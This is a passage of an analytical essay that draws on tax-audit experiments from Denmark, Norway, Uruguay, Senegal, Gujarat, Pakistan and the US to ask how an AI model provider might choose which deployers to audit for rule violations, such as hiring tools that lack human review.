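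Taxpayers with incomes of up to $100,000 reported more income and paid more tax after the letter. The increase was generally larger for those with business income, and a few small groups reported up to $8,000 more. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) analysed the same letters and found no statistically significant effect on people with little opportunity to cheat, meaning those who had neither self-employment nor farm income and paid no estimated tax (quarterly payments on income from which nobody withholds tax).

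The letter may have backfired for the group above $100,000. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), an earlier paper by the same three economists, reported that this group's declared income fell sharply compared with the control group. The fall was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, but the economists suggest that some taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to negotiate has a reason to start with a low figure. A large deployer with its own lawyers might respond similarly to a threatened audit, describing its human review as generously as it can and waiting for the provider to object.

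The department also tried gentler methods. It offered 3,448 taxpayers extra help by telephone, but only 14% called and the offer had no net effect. It sent about 20,000 people a letter about what taxes pay for, which did not help either. Another 20,000 received a letter explaining that most people pay what they owe. Coleman found that this letter modestly raised reported income and tax, but Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found no effect when they analysed the appeals later. General guidance on its own therefore seems to do little to change behaviour.

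*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a much larger experiment, with about 42,800 Danish taxpayers. A month before the 2008 filing deadline, the tax authority told a randomly chosen third of the 25,020 employees in the experiment that it would certainly audit them. It told another third that it would audit half of their group, and it sent the rest no letter. Danish taxpayers get a return that the authority has already filled in, and they can change it before the deadline. Among employees without a letter, 13.4% did so. The letters raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, about an eighth, and almost all of the extra changes increased the tax due. The letter promising a certain audit had about twice the effect of the letter giving a 50% chance.

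The authority sent no letters to self-employed people for administrative reasons. This is unfortunate because they had the most income that nobody else reported.

### Whether the stated odds matter

*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Uruguay that comes closer to a provider's situation, since the recipients were firms. Working with the national tax authority, the researchers sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters gave only general tax information. Others also gave the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty, estimated from random samples of similar firms, so the figures varied randomly between letters. This added information raised firms' later value-added tax payments by roughly 6%, but firms that read a high audit probability paid no more than firms that read a low one. In a separate group, the authority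 told some firms they had a 25% chance of an audit and others a 50% chance, and again the difference had no detectable effect.

Firms in Uruguay also tended to overestimate the chance of an audit before they read the letters. The accurate figures in the letters should therefore have led a firm that weighs the odds to pay less tax, but payments rose. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that audits work somewhat like scarecrows, frightening firms that do not weigh the odds.

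This casts doubt on the deterrence condition, which requires the previous section's hypothetical provider to audit 6.25% of its deployers a year rather than 2%. If deployers behave like the Uruguayan firms, a letter about audits would deter some of them even at 2%, and tripling the audit rate might add little. Lazear's case for concentrating audits on an announced group would also be weaker, because it assumes that firms notice when their own chance of being audited crosses a threshold.

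The Danish result supports the theory better, since the response grew with the stated audit probability. But the Danish letters compared a 50% chance with certainty, and certainty is probably easier to grasp than the difference between 2% and 6%. A provider's realistic audit odds are closer to the Uruguayan range, so I would give Uruguay more weight here.

 

None of these effects measures the share of violators who stop, because a taxpayer can comply a little more, while a deployer either has someone reviewing its rankings or does not. The letters also went to named recipients, who had more reason to worry than a deployer that only hears about an audit programme.

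A provider would struggle to measure the effect on its own deployers. With 200 audits, it can honestly promise a 50% chance of an audit to only 400 deployers, and at a base rate of 3%, about 12 of them would be violators. Deployers also don't send the provider anything like a tax return, so it would have to audit both deployers that received a letter and deployers that didn't to see whether hidden violations fell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1.5%, it would need about 1,500 audits in each group. Among hiring tools, where 10% might violate, it would still need about 430 audits in each group to detect a fall by half.

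### What people do after an audit

The Danish experiment also tested specific deterrence. In 2007, before it sent the letters, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of the 42,800 taxpayers without telling them they were part of a study. A year later, their reported net income had risen by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than that of the unaudited half. That difference was 45% of the amount auditors had added to their returns the year before. The threatening letters had less effect on people who had just been audited, presumably because they already thought another audit likely.

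In 2013 Norway's tax administration picked out about 310,000 people who had claimed large deductions and audited 15,000 of them at random. Auditors worked from the office and each completed about three checks a day. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) left out the self-employed and found that about 20% of the audited wage earners and benefit recipients had to correct their returns. Over the next four years, the audited group claimed 6,707 kroner less in deductions per person than the unaudited group. The audits themselves had removed only about 4,500 kroner per person beyond what ordinary checks removed in the unaudited group. The reduction in later claims was over 2,000 kroner in each of the first two years and about half that in each of the next two.

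The administration used the audit results to train a model that scores how likely a taxpayer is to have claimed too much. Auditors corrected about 5% of returns from taxpayers who scored below 0.25, and those taxpayers' later deductions hardly changed. They corrected more than 40% of returns from taxpayers who scored above 0.75, whose later deductions fell by almost 18,000 kroner over four years. High scorers responded more mostly because auditors found more to correct. The fall in later deductions per krone corrected did not differ significantly between the groups.

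In 2014 the administration audited about 6,500 people whose scores exceeded a threshold. Løyland and colleagues compared otherwise similar people just above and just below the threshold, and found that the audits cut deductions by about 21,000 kroner over three years. This result agrees well with the random experiment and suggests that risk-based selection is better than random selection at changing the behaviour of those audited, as well as at finding violators.

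The lasting effect also makes more audits worthwhile. Løyland and colleagues calculate that the administration could profitably audit people with scores as low as 0.2, although its threshold in 2014 was above 0.75. For the invented provider, an audit is worthwhile only if the deployer has more than a 5% chance of being in violation. If a deployer that fails an audit also complies for a second year, the benefit doubles and the required chance falls to 2.5%. Since 3% of the provider's deployers are violators, even a random audit would then be worthwhile.

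### Mistakes and deliberate violations

That calculation assumes that violators start complying after an audit, but whether they do may depend on why they broke the rule. In *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, Christiansen (2024) studied more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes between 2006 and 2017. Auditors had recorded how willing each taxpayer seemed to be to comply, and Christiansen used these records to separate apparent mistakes from apparent evasion. Over five years, people who seemed to have made mistakes paid additional tax worth 340% of what the audit had uncovered, while those who seemed to have evaded tax deliberately hardly changed their behaviour.

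The labels are auditors' judgements, and some auditors may have marked rude or disorganised people as evaders. Even so, the pattern is nearly the opposite of what the deterrence models predict, since in those models only deliberate violators respond to the threat of an audit. Evaders may have already known the odds, or may have noticed how much the auditor missed.

The Norwegian results seem to conflict with this, since the people with the highest risk scores improved most. But a high risk score predicts that a return contains an error, not why the error was made. A wage earner who claims too large a deduction for travel may have misunderstood the rules, and Løyland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell confusion from evasion.

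A provider's response to a failed audit should depend on whether the firm knew the rule. A small firm that did not know its hiring tool needed human review will probably add it once an auditor explains the rule. A firm that knew the rule and dismissed its reviewers to save money may dismiss them again when the auditor leaves, so the provider would need to audit it again or end its access to the model.

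Christiansen estimates that a tax office could raise 87% more revenue by auditing the people most likely to respond, rather than those who owe most at the time of the audit. In a summary of the work, *Tax Audits* (2024), he concedes that this would move audits from less compliant people to more compliant ones, which the public may find unfair. A model provider has a stronger reason to hesitate, because it aims to prevent harm and deliberate violators may do more of it. Christiansen suggests sending people personal guidance about their likely mistakes instead.

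In 2018 Norway's tax administration randomly divided the roughly 15,000 people with the highest risk scores into three groups. It audited one group, left another to the usual checks, and sent the third a letter asking them to recheck their deductions. The letter said that six in ten taxpayers in their situation make mistakes and that recipients had to provide documents on request. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement*, found that both the letter and the audit reduced deductions that year and the next. An audit cost about five times as much as a letter and reduced deductions about five times as much.

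The letter would compare better with an audit for a provider, because auditing a deployer takes far longer than a third of a day. If an audit costs $4,000 and a tailored letter $40, the letter is better value if it has more than 1% of the audit's effect. The provider could write to every deployer whose traffic looks like hiring or credit decisions and ask who reviews the results. But the Norwegian recipients knew that the tax office could demand documents, and a provider's letter would have less effect if no deployer had ever had to produce any.

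### When an audit finds nothing

Most random audits clear the people they examine, so it matters how those people behave afterwards. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* (Gemmell and Ratto, 2012) compared randomly audited British taxpayers with others and found that those who were cleared complied less afterwards, while those caught underpaying complied more. If the same happened among deployers, a random audit programme that found violations in only 3% of audits could reduce compliance overall.

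Gemmell and Ratto attribute the fall to people who cheated, passed their audit, and learned that auditors can miss cheating. These people then lower their estimate of d, the chance in the deterrence condition that an audit finds a violation.

Another possible explanation is that people believe p, the chance of an audit, is low soon after they have been audited. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought no shell would land there again. The belief is mistaken if the tax office draws names independently each year. Kasper and Rablen (2022), in *Tax Compliance After An Audit*, tested for the effect in a laboratory in Vienna with 273 participants, who received an income each round and decided how much of it to report. Even when participants knew that the chance of an audit was always 10%, they thought an audit less likely just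 after they had had one, and they complied less.

Compliance fell less after an audit when participants knew only that the chance of an audit was between 5% and 15%, because being audited also gave them a reason to think the chance was high. When the experimenters targeted those who reported least, compliance rose after an audit. Audited participants could infer that they had reported less than others and that reporting more would protect them.

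Part of the fall may also be a statistical artefact, because someone who already reports everything cannot report more after an audit, only less. When Kasper and Rablen corrected for such limits, the negative effect in the 10% group became positive.

The British finding is now in doubt. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used a different method and a longer run of data from the same random audit programme, covering more than 53,000 returns. Kasper and Rablen report that the study found no change among people whom auditors had cleared.

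Better evidence supports the idea that weak audits do damage. *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* (Kasper and Alm, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which audits that found most of the undeclared income raised later compliance, while ineffective ones lowered it. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in American tax data. Face-to-face audits generally raised later compliance substantially, but audits by post sometimes reduced it.

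Norway's cheap office audits worked well nonetheless, perhaps because most people who passed never knew about them. The administration contacted people only if it found a problem or needed documents, so someone who cheated successfully usually could not learn that the auditor had missed something. A provider can do the same when it reviews a deployer's traffic or tries out its product. But a deployer that lies on a questionnaire and hears nothing more learns that lying works.

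If a provider does contact a deployer and then clears it, the provider should tell the deployer that it remains in next year's draw. Harrington's scheme from the previous section instead rewards a clean audit with a lower chance of another, which makes the bomb-crater belief correct.

### Conduct that somebody else reports

The Danish audits also found that people evade far less tax on income that someone else reports. Employers, banks and pension funds report about 95% of all net income to the tax authority. People evaded tax on 0.3% of that income, compared with 37% of the income that they alone reported. The second figure is somewhat inflated because self-reported losses cancel out much of self-reported income, which leaves a small total to divide by. If losses are left out, the rates are 0.2% and 15.8%.

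Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes are unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat on their taxes. The study did not randomly assign third-party reporting, so people who choose jobs with reported wages might be more honest. But the gap in evasion between third-party-reported and self-reported income also appears within self-employment income, where people evaded tax on 0.9% of the part that others reported and 11.6% of the rest. Whether people had self-reported income, and how much, also predicted evasion far better than age, sex, marital status or church membership.

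Telemetry already lets a provider check in this way for violations that appear in the traffic. To check human review in the same way, the provider would need records from someone other than the deployer. Many employers manage applications in software from a separate vendor, and the provider could use that vendor's logs to see whether a recruiter opened each application and how often the recruiter departed from the model's ranking. A payment company may know whether a product's customers are adults, and an intermediary knows which deployers share its account. The standard terms described earlier give the provider no right to most of these records, so it would have to require access to them for high-risk uses.

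A provider could also send each deployer a pre-filled attestation, modelled on the pre-filled tax return. The form would state what telemetry suggests, for example that the product ranks about 3,000 job applicants a month. The deployer would correct any errors and add who reviews the rankings. It could still lie about the reviewer, but it could no longer plausibly claim that its product has nothing to do with hiring.

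Tax audits in Denmark increased the income that people reported themselves but had no significant effect on the income that third parties reported for them. This supports the earlier argument for focusing audits on conduct that telemetry does not capture.

### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

Third-party reports are reliable only if the third party has no reason to lie. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that audits can be very unreliable when the audited firm hires the auditor. A provider could face the same problem if it asks deployers for an outside auditor's certificate, expecting it to be more reliable than the deployer's own signature.

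Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private firm, which the plant traditionally chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

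Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

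The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than human review, which may look different on the day of the second visit. Even so, a certificate from an auditor whom the deployer chose and paid deserves little more trust than the deployer's own statement.

Checking the auditors would also be a good use of a small audit budget. Suppose 20 audit firms each certify 50 of the invented provider's 1,000 hiring tools, and the provider uses its 200 audits to recheck ten certificates from each firm. If one firm has wrongly cleared a fifth of its clients, and a recheck finds a violation 80% of the time, the provider has about an 83% chance of catching at least one of that firm's false certificates. It can then stop accepting the firm's work. Losing 50 clients would be a large penalty for the firm, which, unlike a deployer,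 could not escape it by switching to another model.

### When the penalty is loss of access

A taxpayer who fails an audit pays what he owes and remains a taxpayer, whereas a deployer may lose access and move to a rival model. Some effects of tax audits should still apply to deployers, because they do not seem to depend on heavy penalties. Danish auditors rarely imposed fines, since they found it hard to tell fraud from honest error. Another Norwegian study, *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, examined random audits of a single item on the tax return. Those who were caught complied better for six years even though they paid no penalty, which the study attributes partly to getting caught and partly to learning the rules. A provider can therefore expect a warning to correct many honest mistakes, even among deployers that could switch models within two weeks.

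A provider, unlike a tax office, can remove deliberate violators, which lowers its own count of violations. But if a removed deployer runs the same hiring tool on another company's model, job applicants are no better off. To prevent this, providers would have to share information about the deployers they terminate. The tax experiments do not show how well that would work, because taxpayers cannot switch to another tax office.

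The Gujarat plants faced a penalty more like a deployer's. The state regulator can order a plant to close and have its electricity or water cut off, and plants polluted less once the regulator began to receive honest reports. However, a dye factory cannot reopen elsewhere within two weeks, so the plants' response is a better guide to deployers that depend heavily on one provider than to those that already reach several models through an intermediary.

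## Trials and back-tests of ways to choose whom to audit

Tax offices often decide whom to audit by ranking people or firms with a risk score. Researchers have compared such scores with random selection and with inspectors' own choices. A few ran field trials, but most used back-tests, in which they applied a selection rule to past audits and counted what it would have found. Scores do well in back-tests, but in a large trial in Senegal, experienced inspectors did better than the score.

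### Building a risk score

To build a score, a provider starts with the deployers it has already audited and records whether each was in violation. It also records what it knew about each one beforehand, such as its industry and the age of its account. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the audit result from this information, applies the model to all its deployers and ranks them.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used models of this kind since the 1970s. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, report that the basic method has historically been a form of linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted items from a tax return to separate suspect returns from the rest. Researchers now often use a random forest instead, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts returns through a series of yes-or-no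 questions, so the forest can pick up combinations of items that a weighted sum would miss.

A provider that is just starting to audit has no results to learn from, so people have to set the weights in its first score. Senegal's tax administration was in a similar position in 2017, because it had few past audit results in digital form. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, describe how they built a score with it:

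1. They merged each firm's tax declarations with customs records, government payments and reports from its trading partners.
2. They defined four discrepancies, which are conflicts between a firm's declarations and what others reported about it, such as declared sales too low to fit its imports.
3. They defined six anomalies, which are departures from what similar firms declare, such as an unusually low profit margin.
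4. They grouped firms by sector and size, so that each firm was compared only with its peers.
5. They gave each warning sign points according to its severity and weighted discrepancies more heavily, because an anomaly may only reflect a bad year or poor management.
6. They added up the points over four years, with slightly more weight on recent years.

A provider could build its first score in much the same way. If a deployer attested that its product had nothing to do with hiring but its traffic was full of CVs, that would be a discrepancy. A hiring tool that ranks far more applicants than others with a similar number of staff would be an anomaly, since its staff may not have time to review them all.

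### What targeted audits leave out

A provider can train a model on the results of past audits, but the model learns only about the kinds of deployers the provider chose to audit. Suppose the provider has audited hundreds of hiring tools and no tutoring apps. The model may become good at distinguishing hiring tools with violations from those without, but its predictions for tutoring apps will be guesses. If it predicts that tutoring apps are low risk, the provider won't audit them, and no result will correct the prediction. This is called the selective labels problem because the training labels (violation or no violation) exist only for selected cases.

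The audit results can also skew the model's predictions about the deployers that the provider did audit. Suppose auditors visited a few small, quiet firms because former employees had complained, and most turned out to be violators. If the data doesn't include the complaints, the model will rate small, quiet firms as likely violators.

In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to work without random audits, which they did not have for Italy. Their data covered 4.8 million sole proprietors and about 405,000 audits, and they trained a random forest on some of these audits. Among the held-back audits, the tenth that the model ranked lowest contributed only 3% of the evasion detected. The model could identify unproductive audits, but it was harder to know what the agency would have found by auditing other taxpayers instead.

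Battaglini and colleagues used late audits to see what the tax agency had missed. The agency has five years to audit a return, so it audits some returns that it passed over at first. Replacing the worst tenth of audits with the most promising of these returns raised detected evasion by 38% and the amount that taxpayers actually repaid by 29%. However, the agency chose the late audits too. Battaglini and colleagues argue that it has no reason to postpone good cases, since a business may close in the meantime, and they show that late audits yield about as much as others. But the agency never audits most returns, and these could still differ.

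Their other estimate assumes that replacement audits are as productive as the average audit, instead of using the model to pick them. Under that assumption, detected evasion would rise by 6.7%. Replacements would need to be only about 30% as productive as the average audit to keep detected evasion from falling, because the audits they replace detect so little.

This suggests that random audits can be cheap if they replace the least promising targeted ones. The invented provider from earlier sections has 10,000 deployers, 300 of them in violation, and a score with which 200 audits reach 60 violators. If the 20 lowest-ranked audits reach only 3% of those 60, as in Italy, they reach about two violators. Twenty random audits would reach 0.6 on average, so the exchange costs the provider little more than one violator. (The Italian figures measure money rather than numbers of violators, so this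 is only a rough guide.)

### America's random research audits

The IRS avoids the selective labels problem by auditing some tax returns at random. Its National Research Program groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each group. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits look at specific issues. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme audits about 15,000 returns a year, though it has been shrinking.

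The IRS uses the results of its random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, discover new kinds of violation and train its main risk score. It does not train that score on its ordinary audits, even though it has far more of them. Black and colleagues had data on about 72,000 random audits from five years, or about 14,400 a year, and on 792,000 ordinary audits from 2014 alone. At that rate, random audits made up less than 2% of a year's total.

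A provider should not copy that percentage. How much a random sample reveals depends mainly on the number of audits in it, not on their share of the programme. In a programme of 200 audits, 2% is only four, so a small programme has to choose a much larger share of its audits at random to learn anything from them.

Critics object that random audits ignore what the agency already knows about where violations are common. Black and colleagues also note that the research audits understate evasion by people with high incomes. A score trained on a provider's random audits would likewise be too low for deployers that conceal violations well.

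### Testing selection rules on past audits

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both recover unpaid tax and measure how much goes unpaid. They treated the random research audits of 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, a selection rule could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 items of information from each return. The researchers then updated a random forest with the amount of underreported tax that auditors had found on those 600 returns. They delayed these results by a year to imitate the time that real audits take. They drew the first two years' audits at random to give the model initial data, and repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

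The simplest rule, called greedy, picks the returns with the highest predicted underreporting. For each of the 600 audits, an ε-greedy rule picks a return at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the highest-ranked return still available. With ε at 10%, about 60 of the audits are random. An "optimistic" rule adds a bonus to a return's score when predictions for it vary across the trees in the forest, so it favours returns whose predictions are uncertain.

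The researchers also needed to estimate average underreporting across all taxpayers from audits that were mostly not random. One method averages the model's predicted underreporting for every return, audited or not. This uses all the data, but any systematic error in the model biases the estimate. Another method uses only the random audits within the ε-greedy programme, which is unbiased in theory but has a small sample.

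The paper proposes a new rule, Adaptive Bin Sampling, which gives every return some chance of selection, apart from a few top-ranked returns that it may take automatically. It sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, picks a group at random with a higher chance for riskier groups, and then picks a return at random within the group. Because the chance of selecting each return is known, each audit can count for more or less to compensate. The method dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. Applied to deployers, it amounts to

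estimated number of violators = sum of 1 ÷ p over all violators found

where p is the probability that the provider would audit that particular deployer.

Suppose the invented provider puts 1,000 deployers in a high-risk group, which contains 200 of the 300 violators. It audits 160 deployers from that group and 40 from the remaining 9,000. If audits miss nothing, it should find about 32 violators in the high-risk group. Each had a 16% chance of being audited, so each counts as 6.25 violators, which gives an estimate of about 200 for the group. Deployers in the low-risk group had only a 40 in 9,000 chance of being audited, so each violator found there counts as 225. In nearly two years out of three, the provider will find no violators in the low-risk group, and its total estimate will be about 200. If it finds one, the estimate rises to about 425. The estimates average out to the true figure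 of 300 over many years, but any single year's can be far off. Moving more audits into the low-risk group would make the estimate steadier, but the provider would find fewer violators.

The back-test shows the same trade-off. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate over the 20 runs was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs.

| Selection rule | Underreported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding less than $200 |
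|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Optimistic | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 39% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, highest yield | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

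Every targeted rule found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection. The differences between the targeted rules are small enough to be due to chance, so the back-test showed little or no detectable drop in the unpaid tax found when random audits were added. Making 10% of the audits random cut the bias of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%.

Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because US agencies often need provably unbiased estimates. A provider has no such obligation and may care more about total error, which combines bias and spread (as the square root of the sum of their squares). By that measure, ordinary ε-greedy with the model's estimate did best, with a typical error of about 10%, compared with 15% for fully random audits and at least 25% for adaptive bins.

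The advantage may not carry over to a provider. About half of the randomly selected returns contained at least $200 of underreporting, so the model learned a lot from even a few dozen random audits. If only 3% of deployers were violators, forty random audits would find about one. A model trained on so few cases could be badly wrong, which would make its estimate wrong too. In its first years, the provider would do better to keep its random audits separate and accept a wide margin of error.

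The rarity of violations also matters for the greedy rule, which was surprisingly good at finding unpaid tax without deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident, because the model made mistakes and the mix of returns changed each year. They warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. This kind of back-test also leaves out deterrence, because the taxpayers had filed their returns long before anyone tested the rules.

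### Inspectors against an algorithm

A back-test assumes that every audit the rule selects takes place, but in the Senegal trial inspectors did not always carry out the selected audits. Tax offices chose half of their in-person audits as usual, and the other half were selected using the hand-built score. The researchers divided desk audits, which an inspector does alone from the office, in a similar way but drew a small share at random. In 2019 the programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres.

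*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that audits selected by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those inspectors chose, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They did not reduce corruption either. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

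These figures have changed considerably between versions. The 2022 draft, which used incomplete results and compared only audits that inspectors had started, found roughly equal evasion under both methods. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer also reported similar amounts, and said the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. When Bachas and colleagues released the paper in 2025, the abstract reported that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion. The World Bank's current version gives 47%, as do the data and code that Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) released in January. None of the abstracts explains the change.

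The number to use is 47%, because two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), re-ran the code that month and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. Their check rules out some errors, such as miscopied numbers, but does not test whether the researchers chose the right method. The size of the algorithm's disadvantage is therefore less certain than the finding that its completion rate was lower, which appears in every version.

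Inspectors could tell which cases they had not chosen themselves, because a spreadsheet marked them as "New methods". The researchers had put each inspector's cases in random order but could not make anyone follow it. A provider can avoid part of this problem by giving its auditors, or an outside firm, a single list that does not show how each deployer was chosen. It should also count the audits that nobody completes, because the sample is no longer random if auditors drop the random cases that look dull.

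The inspectors may also have known things that were not in the data. The administration had third-party information on only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 draft, audits selected by score were more likely to uncover evasion than those selected by inspectors when the administration had this information about a firm, and less likely when it did not. This preliminary result suggests that a provider could rely on a score where it can read the traffic and on staff judgement where it cannot, as with many customers who use a cloud platform.

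Algorithms did much better in another Senegalese trial, on property tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods in Dakar either to officials who valued each property by judgement or to an algorithm. The average gap between assessed and market values was 45% smaller with the algorithm than with the officials. A version that used only remotely collected data did better still, with a gap 56% smaller than the officials', because officials had entered some property characteristics wrongly in the field.

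Knebelmann and colleagues point out that they could calibrate their algorithm on correct values, because professional assessors had valued 4,916 properties for them. The audit trial had no comparable data, because nobody knew in advance how much tax each firm evaded. For a provider, the closest equivalent would be thorough random audits. The success of the remote version is also a reason to prefer telemetry over deployers' own descriptions as an input to the score when both are available.

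The evidence from Gujarat also favours experienced inspectors, although it compares their choices with random selection, not with an algorithm's. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and colleagues, describes a trial in which the state's pollution regulator doubled its inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own choices. The researchers fitted a model to the results and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. Gujarat's inspectors knew from earlier visits which plants were dirty. A provider's first auditors will have no such experience with deployers, so their judgement may be less useful.

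Staff judgement can also matter after selection, when cases are assigned. In Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly varied whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. Suggesting a completion date raised the on-time share by about 4 points. A provider that automates selection may still want a person to assign auditors to complex cases, such as a hospital's triage tool.

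### Choosing by what an audit will change

In all of these comparisons, a rule scores well by finding violations. But the earlier evidence from Norway and Denmark showed that some people change their behaviour much more than others after an audit, so a tax office could also try to predict how much each person would change.

Pakistan has unusually good data for this because of a legal dispute. Taxpayers challenged the tax authority's risk-based selection in court, partly because the criteria were secret and might discriminate. While the cases were pending, the authority had to choose whom to audit by computer ballots, which it held in public. (A provider that keeps its score secret, as the IRS does, might face similar complaints from customers.)

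Lacoste and Farooq (2026), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used income tax audits from two years of fully random selection to predict three things for each taxpayer: the revenue an audit would recover at once, its effect on the tax the person would pay later, and its cost. Leaving aside the burden on the taxpayer, which the full formula also includes, they rank people by

(revenue recovered now + change in later revenue) ÷ cost of the audit

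Lacoste and Farooq then applied their ranking to later years, when the authority had gone back to targeting. For 2016, the first such year, they calculate that the authority's audits raised $0.21 for each dollar spent, while their ranking would have raised $3.59. They also find that targeting people by immediate recovery alone is worse than targeting them by long-run effect. When auditors uncover a large amount at once, some people seem to leave the formal economy, and the state loses their future tax. Similarly, a deployer might switch to another provider's model after a harsh audit.

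The $3.59 is a prediction, since nobody has yet used this ranking to choose whom to audit. Another study of Pakistan's random audits, *A Bird in the Hand* by Best, Shah and Waseem, examined value-added tax and found that almost a third of firms evaded it. The audits detected substantial amounts but had no measurable effect on later behaviour across more than ten outcomes. Both findings can be true, because income tax may work differently and an average effect of zero can include people who improve and others who get worse. But if audits have little effect on average, a model's predictions about who will respond are harder to trust.

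A provider could not copy this method until many years from now, because it would need thousands of random audits to estimate how different deployers respond, plus a second audit of each deployer to see whether it had changed. The provider can still record whether each deployer stayed and whether it fixed the violation, and use these results when revising its score.

### Who bears the audits

Who gets audited also depends on what the score predicts. Black and colleagues studied this with the American random audits, which show what an accurate allocation would look like. The share of people who misreport more than $200 rises with income, and the amounts are largest in the top tenth by income. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than any better-off group.

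More accurate models made this mismatch worse when they predicted only whether a return contained a misreport, moving audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. When the researchers instead trained a model to predict the amount of underreported tax, it moved audits strongly towards high-income taxpayers and recovered significantly more revenue. A model that predicts only whether there is a misreport ranks a near-certain $300 error above a one-in-three chance of a $100,000 error, while a model that predicts amounts does the reverse.

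The researchers also tried standard techniques for making algorithms fairer. These reduced some of the disparities between income groups but cost a lot of revenue. Less revenue was lost when the researchers simply required audit rates to rise with income.

When Black and colleagues instead maximised revenue per dollar of audit cost, almost all the audits fell on people with lower incomes, even with the model that predicts amounts. The IRS usually audits people with low incomes by post, which is cheap, while complicated returns need interviews or visits from trained examiners. This difference in cost may help explain why audit rates fell more for high earners as the agency's budget shrank. Between 2010 and 2016, the rate for people earning between $1 million and $5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%, while the overall rate fell from 1% to 0.5%.

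In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues later estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not know anyone's race when it selects returns. Much of the gap arose among people who claim a tax credit for low-income workers. In their simulations, selecting returns by total underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates. A provider's score could likewise single out deployers from one country without using country as an input, if it relied on something closely related, such as the language of the requests.

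Small deployers could end up in the position of low-income taxpayers. Suppose a small hiring tool ranks 200 applicants a year, has a 20% chance of being in violation and costs $2,000 to audit. A large one ranks 100,000 applicants, has a 10% chance of being in violation and costs $20,000 to audit. A provider with $20,000 to spend has the following options.

| | Expected violations found | Expected applicants affected by them |
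|---|---|---|
| Ten small deployers | 2 | 400 |
| One large deployer | 0.1 | 10,000 |

A provider that judges its audit team by the number of violations found, or by the share of audits that find one, will audit small deployers almost exclusively. If it instead counts the people affected, it will start with large deployers. The provider also has a commercial reason to prefer either of the first two measures, since large deployers bring in most of its revenue and are more likely to resist audits.

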